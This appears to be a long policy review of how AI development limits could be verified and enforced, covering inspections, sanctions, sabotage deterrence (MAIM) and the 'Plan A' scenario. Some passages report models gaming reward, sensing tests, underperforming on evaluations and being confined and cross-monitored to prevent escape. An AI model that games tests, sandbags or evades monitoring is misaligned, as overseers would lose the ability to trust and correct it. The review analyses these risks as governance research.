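Research is harder to inspect than hardware, because a researcher can have an important idea far from any data centre. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to work on frontier AI or advanced chips. If dozens of them suddenly stopped publishing or left their jobs for an unknown employer, other governments would have reason to ask why.

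Inspectors could also interview staff, and an agreement could protect and reward those who report violations. Whistleblowing requires no new technology and can reveal violations of almost any rule, including rules about research. But Baker and colleagues note that nobody can predict how many whistleblowers will come forward, especially in a country that punishes them. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants in a state without its consent, but other countries may not believe evidence from an agency that keeps its sources secret.

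The estimates of readiness below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart, with allowance for the doubts of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it shows | How intrusive | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registry | What a state says it owns, and where | Low | Under a year |
| Satellites and spying | Large hidden sites, suspicious purchases | Needs no consent | In use now |
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Moderate: inspectors enter the site | Under a year |
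| Network limits | Chips cannot easily join a large training run | Moderate: no access to code | Soon, with modified equipment |
| Re-running samples | Declared work really took place | High: needs code and models | Probably years |
| Devices beside chips | Work matches the declaration | High: devices handle sensitive data | Two to three years, perhaps more |
| New functions inside chips | Location and use, from a distance | Few visits, but great trust in the maker | At least two years, then slow replacement |
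| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | High: exposes people and secrets | Ready, but results uncertain |

### The odds of escaping notice

No method in the table is reliable on its own, so most proposals combine several. Suppose a state hides a data centre and its rival has six ways of looking for it, each with a 40% chance of success. If the six are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so at least one would find the site about 95% of the time.

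The calculation changes if one weakness can defeat every check. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has found a hiding place where no check works, perhaps a military base that is closed to inspectors and staffed by people who will not talk. If each check still has a 40% chance of success overall, it must succeed half the time in the other 80% of cases. The state's chance of escaping detection is then 20% plus 80% of the chance that every check fails in those cases.

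| Number of checks | Chance of escape if independent | Chance of escape with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 6 | 5% | 21% |

With the shared weakness, doubling the number of checks from six to 12 would lower the chance of escape only from 21% to 20%. Adding one check that works even in the perfect hiding place, with the same 40% chance of success, would lower it to 13%. A governing body should therefore fund methods that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification with this in mind. One uses the chips, two use separate devices, and three depend on people. Those three could still fail together if everyone involved was loyal or afraid.

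### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it joined, the Soviet Union set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat to develop such weapons. By some estimates, the whole programme eventually employed 60,000 people.

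In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the US government could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

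The case shows why it is risky to rely on whistleblowers. The 60,000 people in the programme all lived in a closed country with a powerful secret police, and many knew only their own part of the work, so their chances of exposing it were not independent. If they had been independent, even a one-in-10,000 chance per person per year would almost certainly have been enough to expose the programme within a year.

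Inspectors might have struggled to detect violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

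### Missiles that inspectors could count

The American and Soviet missile treaties had far better verification. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned medium-range missiles, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 by the end of its 13-year inspection period. The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range weapons, raised the quota to 28. Inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured them with simple tools. Each side could also station up to 30 monitors outside certain missile factories on the other's territory to check what came out.

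New START, which replaced the 1991 treaty, allowed 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 in all, and had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons by early 2023. Baker found no known major failure in any of these three inspection systems, though undetected violations would not appear in that record.

The inspectors visited only declared sites. Satellites and spies had to find anything else, and intelligence rather than inspections led the United States to accuse Russia of building a banned medium-range missile. The IAEA had the same gap in Iraq, which came close to making a nuclear weapon at secret sites by the early 1990s while inspectors were visiting the declared ones. Governments then negotiated wider powers for the agency, including access to suspicious undeclared sites, but many states have not accepted them.

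Inspectors can count AI chips much as they counted missiles, and a large data centre is hard to move. But checking what a data centre is doing is more like inspecting a biology lab, because dangerous work resembles harmless work and a trained model is easy to copy. The missile treaties are therefore a good model for tracking chips but a poor one for checking how they are used.

Baker also notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. For example, Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. He recommends starting AI inspections with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they want to. He calculates that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than roughly what states already accept for nuclear inspections, so cost should not be a great obstacle. The IAEA's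 verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, which would have bought fewer than 5,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

### When less hardware is enough

Hidden sites will become harder to find as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The site needed to train it would shrink from a building with cooling towers to little more than a shipping container. Faster chips would shrink it further, and a state could also split the training across several smaller sites.

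Lowering the training limit each year would keep pace, but would bring more data centres and owners under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking and monitoring at declared sites could cope with that at a higher cost, but that the search for hidden sites would eventually fail.

Higher monitoring costs alone could end an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development and finds that they can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Growing computing power makes the pause harder to sustain because it also shortens the time available to respond to cheating.

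Scher and colleagues propose research restrictions that would slow the improvement of algorithms but are hard to verify. Small experiments need few chips, and a new algorithm may fit on a few pages. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, the methods that did least to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme while it was growing.

### What should a limit measure?

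If computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, states could limit ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4.

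OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to less than 2.3. Pachocki argues that this seemingly small change produced new abilities in mathematics and hacking that nobody could have predicted from the number. Ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, but he expects perplexity to stay informative.

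Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better. On 30 November, OpenAI endorsed perplexity as a basis for such limits, "alongside other evaluations", in *People must remain in control of the future*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. It also reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different companies are not directly comparable.

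Perplexity reflects some progress that a limit on computing power misses. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better measure than computing power alone because so much recent progress comes from using chips more efficiently.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. His main objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. IT之家 reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

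| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that developers would find ways to manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning. Badly set rewards could then teach models to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor.

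Pachocki had already conceded the main point. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he acknowledged, including that perplexity misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. The two scientists therefore agree on what the measure leaves out, but disagree about whether it is still good enough to base a common limit on. Kaplan's figures are a strong reason not to use perplexity alone, but OpenAI does not propose doing so.

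Neither plan settles how rival governments would check the results. Inspectors would need access to the actual model and would have to test it on material its developer had not seen. A developer trying to stay under a limit would want its model to do badly, and making a model perform worse is easier than making it perform better. Tests of ability have the same problem, and Kaplan warns that models are becoming more aware of when someone is testing them.

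Computing power is harder to fake than test results, and inspectors can limit it before training starts rather than after a dangerous model exists. States could therefore have inspectors keep enforcing a limit on computing power, and use perplexity and tests of ability to decide when to lower it. A developer that faked a weak result might delay the next cut, but it would still have to obey the current limit.

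## Enforcement, deterrence and states that stay outside

Inspectors who find a banned training run can report it but cannot stop it. Governments would have to stop it, and the offender might be the United States or China. A breakout is a party's secret or open return to forbidden AI development in order to gain a lead. Its rivals might have little time to act before that lead becomes decisive, a period called the response window. A penalty that takes effect after this window closes is useless, however severe it is.

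### From withdrawal to force

The easiest response to a breakout is for other states to stop complying too. If China exceeded a training limit, the United States could exceed it as well, and both could later return to the limit. But this would only restart the race, with the state that cheated ahead.

Members could also cut the offender off from new chips and from the shared benefits of AI. The cutoff would hurt a country that imports its hardware, though that country would keep the chips it already had. The cutoff would seriously harm the United States only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands turned against their most important ally.

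Wider sanctions on trade and finance are the next step. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions on a state that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United States would classify most of the detailed plan and issue a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

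Measures stronger than sanctions include sabotage and open force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

| Response | Cost to those who use it | Risk of escalation | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching withdrawal | Low, but the race resumes | Low | Weeks to months |
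| Loss of chips and benefits | Lost sales | Low to moderate | Months to years |
| Trade and financial sanctions | High against a large economy | Moderate | Usually years |
| Covert sabotage, cyberattack | Low, unless exposed | High | Days to months |
| Strikes on data centres | Possibly war | Extreme against a nuclear power | Hours |

The fastest responses are also the most dangerous. If members set the limit well below the level of AI they fear, they would have more time to respond to a violation and could rely on slower, safer measures.

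Penalties also have to be larger when violations are harder to detect. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gained 23 points by racing while its rival held back. If rivals catch 70% of violations, the penalty must exceed 33 points to remove the incentive to race. This assumes that rivals can still impose the penalty, which they might not be able to do once the offender has superintelligence.

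### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into domination. A threatened power would spy on the rival's project and disable it, covertly if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Since each power could do this to the others, none would dare to bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation.

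Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the paper they criticise mixes a prediction about how states will behave with advice about how they should. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the prediction some support, suggesting that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may be the default. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes.

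The advice for making such a standoff less dangerous is that states tell each other what would provoke them and how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope these measures would prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

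MAIM can work only if rivals can see a dangerous project, have usable means of stopping it, know what would provoke an attack and can keep the attack from turning into a general war.

### Seeing the project in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals could easily misjudge each other's progress. They can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report, or at one of many laboratories they were not watching closely. Spies who measure a rival's progress may steal its methods too, so the rival will try to keep them out or mislead them.

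Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Its opponent's spies detect 90% of real bids, but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when there is no bid. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an innocent project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. This is true, but a threat to attack gives a project's owners an extra reason to hide it. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that security at most AI companies is lax, which helps foreign spies. Continued lax security would therefore make MAIM easier to sustain, but it would also leave the companies' models easy to steal.

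### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could cripple a frontier project because its data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to hide easily underground and depend on fragile supply chains. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND repeats an objection he had made earlier with two colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

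If a forbidden project were concentrated at a few sites, an attacker might need to hit only those. But Wildeford and Delaney note that the project's owner could rebuild them or move the work elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that hackers could stop the project instead, because even states with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage in wartime. AI might also fix software flaws faster than attackers could find them, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. As algorithms improve and developers learn to train models across many small sites, attackers would also have fewer useful targets for missiles.

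The RAND researchers also object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If a state values winning at 100, accepting limits at 40 and losing its project to sabotage at 30, it will race unless sabotage is more than 86% likely to succeed. Adding other penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of chips, would make sabotage a better deterrent. If they reduced the value of a failed attempt to zero, a 60% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the state.

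Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could help even against a state that raced anyway, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to stop or negotiate would reveal its intentions. Those benefits are real, but they only delay the race and give warning of it.

### Where the line is

A missile launch is a clear event, whereas AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a developer could approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war.

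Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke such a response.

An observer would struggle to tell in which month engineers stopped making the important decisions in AI research, because the work happens inside a company and models already do part of it. A cyberattack that blacked out American cities, by contrast, would be obvious to everyone. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that the step from automated research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. An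 earlier threshold would be safer but would also prohibit more work that governments and companies consider normal.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's AI project has to consider how that power will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. That dominance would also be uncertain. Patell and Guest note that even a state with powerful AI would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be technically demanding.

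Hendrycks and Khoja see threats of sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger. At present, few governments would accept that a training run justifies a missile strike, and the UN Charter allows force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because any disruption slows the project. But it also proposes a ladder of escalating sabotage in which early attacks signal a rival's growing alarm. An attack can't send that signal if engineers blame a faulty chip for the corrupted training run. Revealing who did it would make the warning clear but would also invite retaliation.

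### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers a response | A nuclear attack | AI progress that a rival considers dangerous |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect missile launches | Rivals must infer what happens inside a data centre |
| Speed | Missiles arrive in minutes, but surviving forces can retaliate later | Sabotage must come before the lead is decisive |
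| Second strike | Submarines can survive an attack and reply | The winner might be able to block any reply |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that prevented nuclear war during the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy it. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes building superintelligence. He and his colleagues therefore expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each state watches the other for signs of a breakthrough or an imminent attack.

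Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that MAIM does not need a second strike because it works by pre-emption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China now has several hundred warheads. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before it had tested a bomb, and decided against it.

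Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect themselves by spreading out, reinforcing and even concealing their AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is right, MAIM would prepare states for the wrong danger. But his plan would make an arms control agreement harder, because inspectors would need to find and count the data centres he suggests hiding.

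### Deterrence as a way to buy time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing, deterrence and cooperation in a series of payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then turn it into a stag hunt by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because it increases several kinds of catastrophic risk. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may be hard to turn into domination when rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. They raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 because it lets states work together on safety.

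Only the order of these values is meant to matter, so the tables cannot show how confident a state should be in its rival. The last change also depends on states using a pause well. If they used it to prepare for the next race, joint restraint would be worth much less than 5.

They reach no firm verdict on deterrence itself. It might slow the most advanced projects and give engineers time to solve safety problems, but it might also escalate to nuclear war or encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their rivals. They prefer cooperation, partly because agreed checks and penalties are unlikely to increase the chance of war. This argument is more convincing for inspections and trade penalties than for an agreement with force as the last resort. If China rejected an inspection and then ignored sanctions, other states would face the same dangerous choices under such an agreement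 as under MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, so the ability to sabotage each other may give them a reason to negotiate. An agreement would then make sabotage less likely, because states could rely on inspections instead of guesses and try milder penalties first.

### Giving other states a veto on the race

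If only two powers enforce deterrence, every other state depends on their judgement. The two might both miss a breakout, or agree to ignore each other's. Instead, several sovereign states could each be able to stop a project. In an ambitious version, an international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few remote sites, and votes from perhaps 30% of its members would be enough to switch a site off. States with suitable weapons would also remain able to destroy the sites if the organisation failed or someone seized control of it.

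Before such a body existed, France, Britain and other European states could announce in general terms which AI developments they would regard as a threat. They could respond first with market restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and with missile strikes only as a last resort. European governments might find it easier than Washington or Beijing to present such a warning as defensive, because they are not close to winning the race.

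Those threats would be hard to believe at the top of the ladder. France and Britain have relied on an alliance with the United States since 1949, and Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. A mistaken attack would also become more likely as more states gained the power to attack. If each state had a 2% chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 4% a year with two states and 11% with six.

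European and Asian states can make more believable threats that stop short of military force. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping and servicing its chipmaking machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. If the two countries jointly announced that they would do so when a developer crossed a stated limit, they could impose a heavy penalty. These measures would work slowly, so the countries would have to choose a limit that left plenty of time to respond.

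### What a holdout can do

A holdout is a state that has relevant capability but stays outside an agreement. Most holdouts could not build superintelligence from scratch. At the training speed assumed earlier, a country with 1,000 H100 chips would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the leading developers would move much further ahead in that time.

Theft would remove most of that delay, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A thief would still need skilled engineers and enough chips to use the model well, but could then attack other countries' networks or help other states and groups do so.

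An open-weight release legally gives the model to every state outside an agreement. Sanctions cannot undo the release because, as ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* points out, an open model has no kill switch. The agreement would therefore have to regulate its own members' laboratories by requiring strong security and forbidding the release of the most dangerous models.

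A small holdout could also host a company that wanted to escape the rules. Members could refuse to sell the state chips, bar its banks from their markets or withdraw military protection. Their task would be harder if the state already had a good model, and harder still if it had nuclear weapons.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. This is partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because American alliances protected many countries that had no bomb of their own. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to press them to end secret weapons work. South Africa, which had no such protector, dismantled its six bombs after its security improved and its white government prepared to give up power.

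Some states that stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited from waiting. India never joined and tested several nuclear bombs in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions, lifted most of them within about three years, and agreed in 2008 to civilian nuclear trade with India. It wanted India as a partner, and members of an AI agreement might make similar exceptions for states they needed.

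Iran's case shows how long sanctions can take. The UN Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. By the time Western measures had roughly halved its oil exports, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The pressure helped produce the 2015 deal, under which Iran gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

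In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack can destroy equipment and still leave the attacker knowing less about what remains. After an attack on a data centre, copies of the model might remain.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2017 the Security Council had banned most of its exports, but North Korea had tested five more bombs and a missile that could probably reach the United States. China did not want the regime to collapse and never completely cut off trade with it. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in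 2011 in a revolt that NATO aircraft supported.

ISS Africa is more hopeful, arguing that the two Cold War superpowers built the non-proliferation system once they were roughly equal, and that near-equality between the United States and China could likewise make AI governance possible. Equality may help, but the superpowers agreed to the partial test ban without it in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Even a close partnership between Washington and Beijing might not persuade a state to join if it felt safer outside.

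### Pressure on a nuclear-armed holdout

North Korea has little trade left for new sanctions to block, and an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war. It is also well placed to steal an AI model. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The most practical defences are better security at AI companies and Chinese control over the chips, electricity and internet connections that North Korea gets through China.

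Russia is harder to isolate. It has a much larger economy, more engineers and a far bigger nuclear arsenal. Traders still get some advanced chips past Western export controls by shipping them through other countries, and China could do far more to stop them than the West can alone.

Better security would keep the most advanced models from North Korea, but it might make Russia more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals' projects and stealing their best models. The members of an agreement could reduce that risk by offering Russia supervised use of advanced models and letting its experts take part in inspections. They could withdraw this access if Russia cheated, and Russia could investigate a threatening project through inspections instead of attacking it.

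## How long a managed transition can last

Inspections and penalties may hold back a race for a while, but most proposals treat restraint as temporary. An agreement therefore needs a plan for how long it should last and what its members should do in the meantime. The most detailed plan so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that starts in July 2026. The project is an American non-profit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

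### Plan A, stage by stage

Plan A recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will do. Its authors think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the contributors, explains that American leaders in the scenario make only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe.

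In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. The first stage of the deal is meant to assure each country that the other is not racing in secret. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. They are expected to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and China is assumed to hide the rest. The deal begins about a year before AI can automate the engineering behind new models. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later.

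In the early 2030s companies keep improving their AI, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together and by the same amount. Developers must publish their research methods but not their models' weights. This lets outsiders check the work and helps slower companies and countries catch up. It also deliberately makes new methods less profitable. The plan is for most progress to come from additional chips, because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre.

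Progress stops in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts. Such systems could do much of the research needed to make superintelligence safe, but should still be weak enough to confine. Their data centres would have internet connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve the problem in a few years, but doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in ten years.

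The pause would still feel fast to the people living through it. The economy would double every year, only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a state dividend would support everyone. Governments would cap growth partly to protect the agreement. According to a calculation in Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would be nine times larger than China's after ten years and could overwhelm it.

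In 2040 the governments decide they can trust their AIs, and give them the final say over a few decisions that could be fatal, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy. The AIs then begin to build superintelligence. The pause can continue past 2040 for as long as the safety problem remains unsolved.

Plan A is also designed to make the build-up of compute reversible. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless the other country keeps sending them coded permission. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new data centres, so that neither starts the next race with far more compute than it had in 2029.

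### Objections to the plan

Plan A's proponents accept that it probably won't happen, but they still want to propose it to the Trump administration and its successors because drastic action may become more acceptable as AI affects more people's lives. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that US regulation would slow China too, because Chinese developers build heavily on American work.

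Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good inspections do not determine which country ends up more powerful. Plan A appeals to China because it offers access to American methods and time to catch up, but Washington is likely to reject a deal for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept China behind as containment.

A reader of the announcement added that a deal could make ordinary Chinese people richer while weakening Xi Jinping and his circle. The AI Futures Project replied that China's leaders are on course to lose the race, which would put them in greater danger. That gives Beijing a reason to sign but does not address Friedman's point about Washington. Kokotajlo's response to that point resembles the Manhattan Trap argument, warning that superintelligence could turn on its American owners or help a president become a dictator.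 This would persuade only an administration that already believed those risks were real.

Other critics fear what governments would do with so much control. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who says the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian but its proposals are "profoundly authoritarian". To limit this danger, the plan has each country regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them. It also requires companies to publish the values they train into their AIs, so that nobody can secretly build an army of AIs loyal to one person.

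Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the threat to destroy data centres is safer than it looks. It would let any of a few powers shut down everyone's AI, including its own, and he prefers this to a system in which a few powers can shut down their enemies' AI and keep their own. But the threat does not protect citizens whose own government abuses the AI it is allowed to keep.

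Regulators might also fail to keep up. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its model subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The reader doubted that such regulation could slow progress to less than half its normal speed, and thought governments would do much better at controlling chips and factories.

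### Why an agreement has a clock

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause like Plan A's could last if each side feared that the other would cheat. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower secretly restarts, its capability, B, grows at the rate

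dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · p(B) + δ · (L − B)

The first part of the equation is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a. Research capacity grows at rate γ over time t as the follower acquires compute, and p(B) is the boost its researchers get from their own AI. The second part is diffusion, the ideas that reach the follower from the leader. L is the leader's capability, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month (10.6% in the main example).

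Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as less is left to copy. So although the follower is only six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

A simpler version with made-up numbers shows why more compute matters. Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind. Each month it gains four points from its own research and closes 15% of the remaining gap by copying, so it catches up in about ten months. If extra compute doubles its own research to eight points a month, it catches up in about seven, although the visible gap at the start is the same.

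In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. The later a follower cheats, the faster it can do research and the less time the leader has to respond before being overtaken. Inspectors then need a higher chance of detecting a breakout in any given month, so the two countries have to pay for more monitoring.

Gan calculates what chance of discovery would deter cheating by giving each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, but if its rival finds out in time, the two countries race. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

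A 32% chance of discovering a breakout within a 12-month window requires enough monitoring for an average discovery rate of 0.032 per month. A six-month window requires twice that rate. In general, the required monthly rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1).

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will give up as much as 1.5 for monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions, that allows a monitoring rate of 0.0556 a month. This rate is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, a threshold he calls the critical window.

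| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
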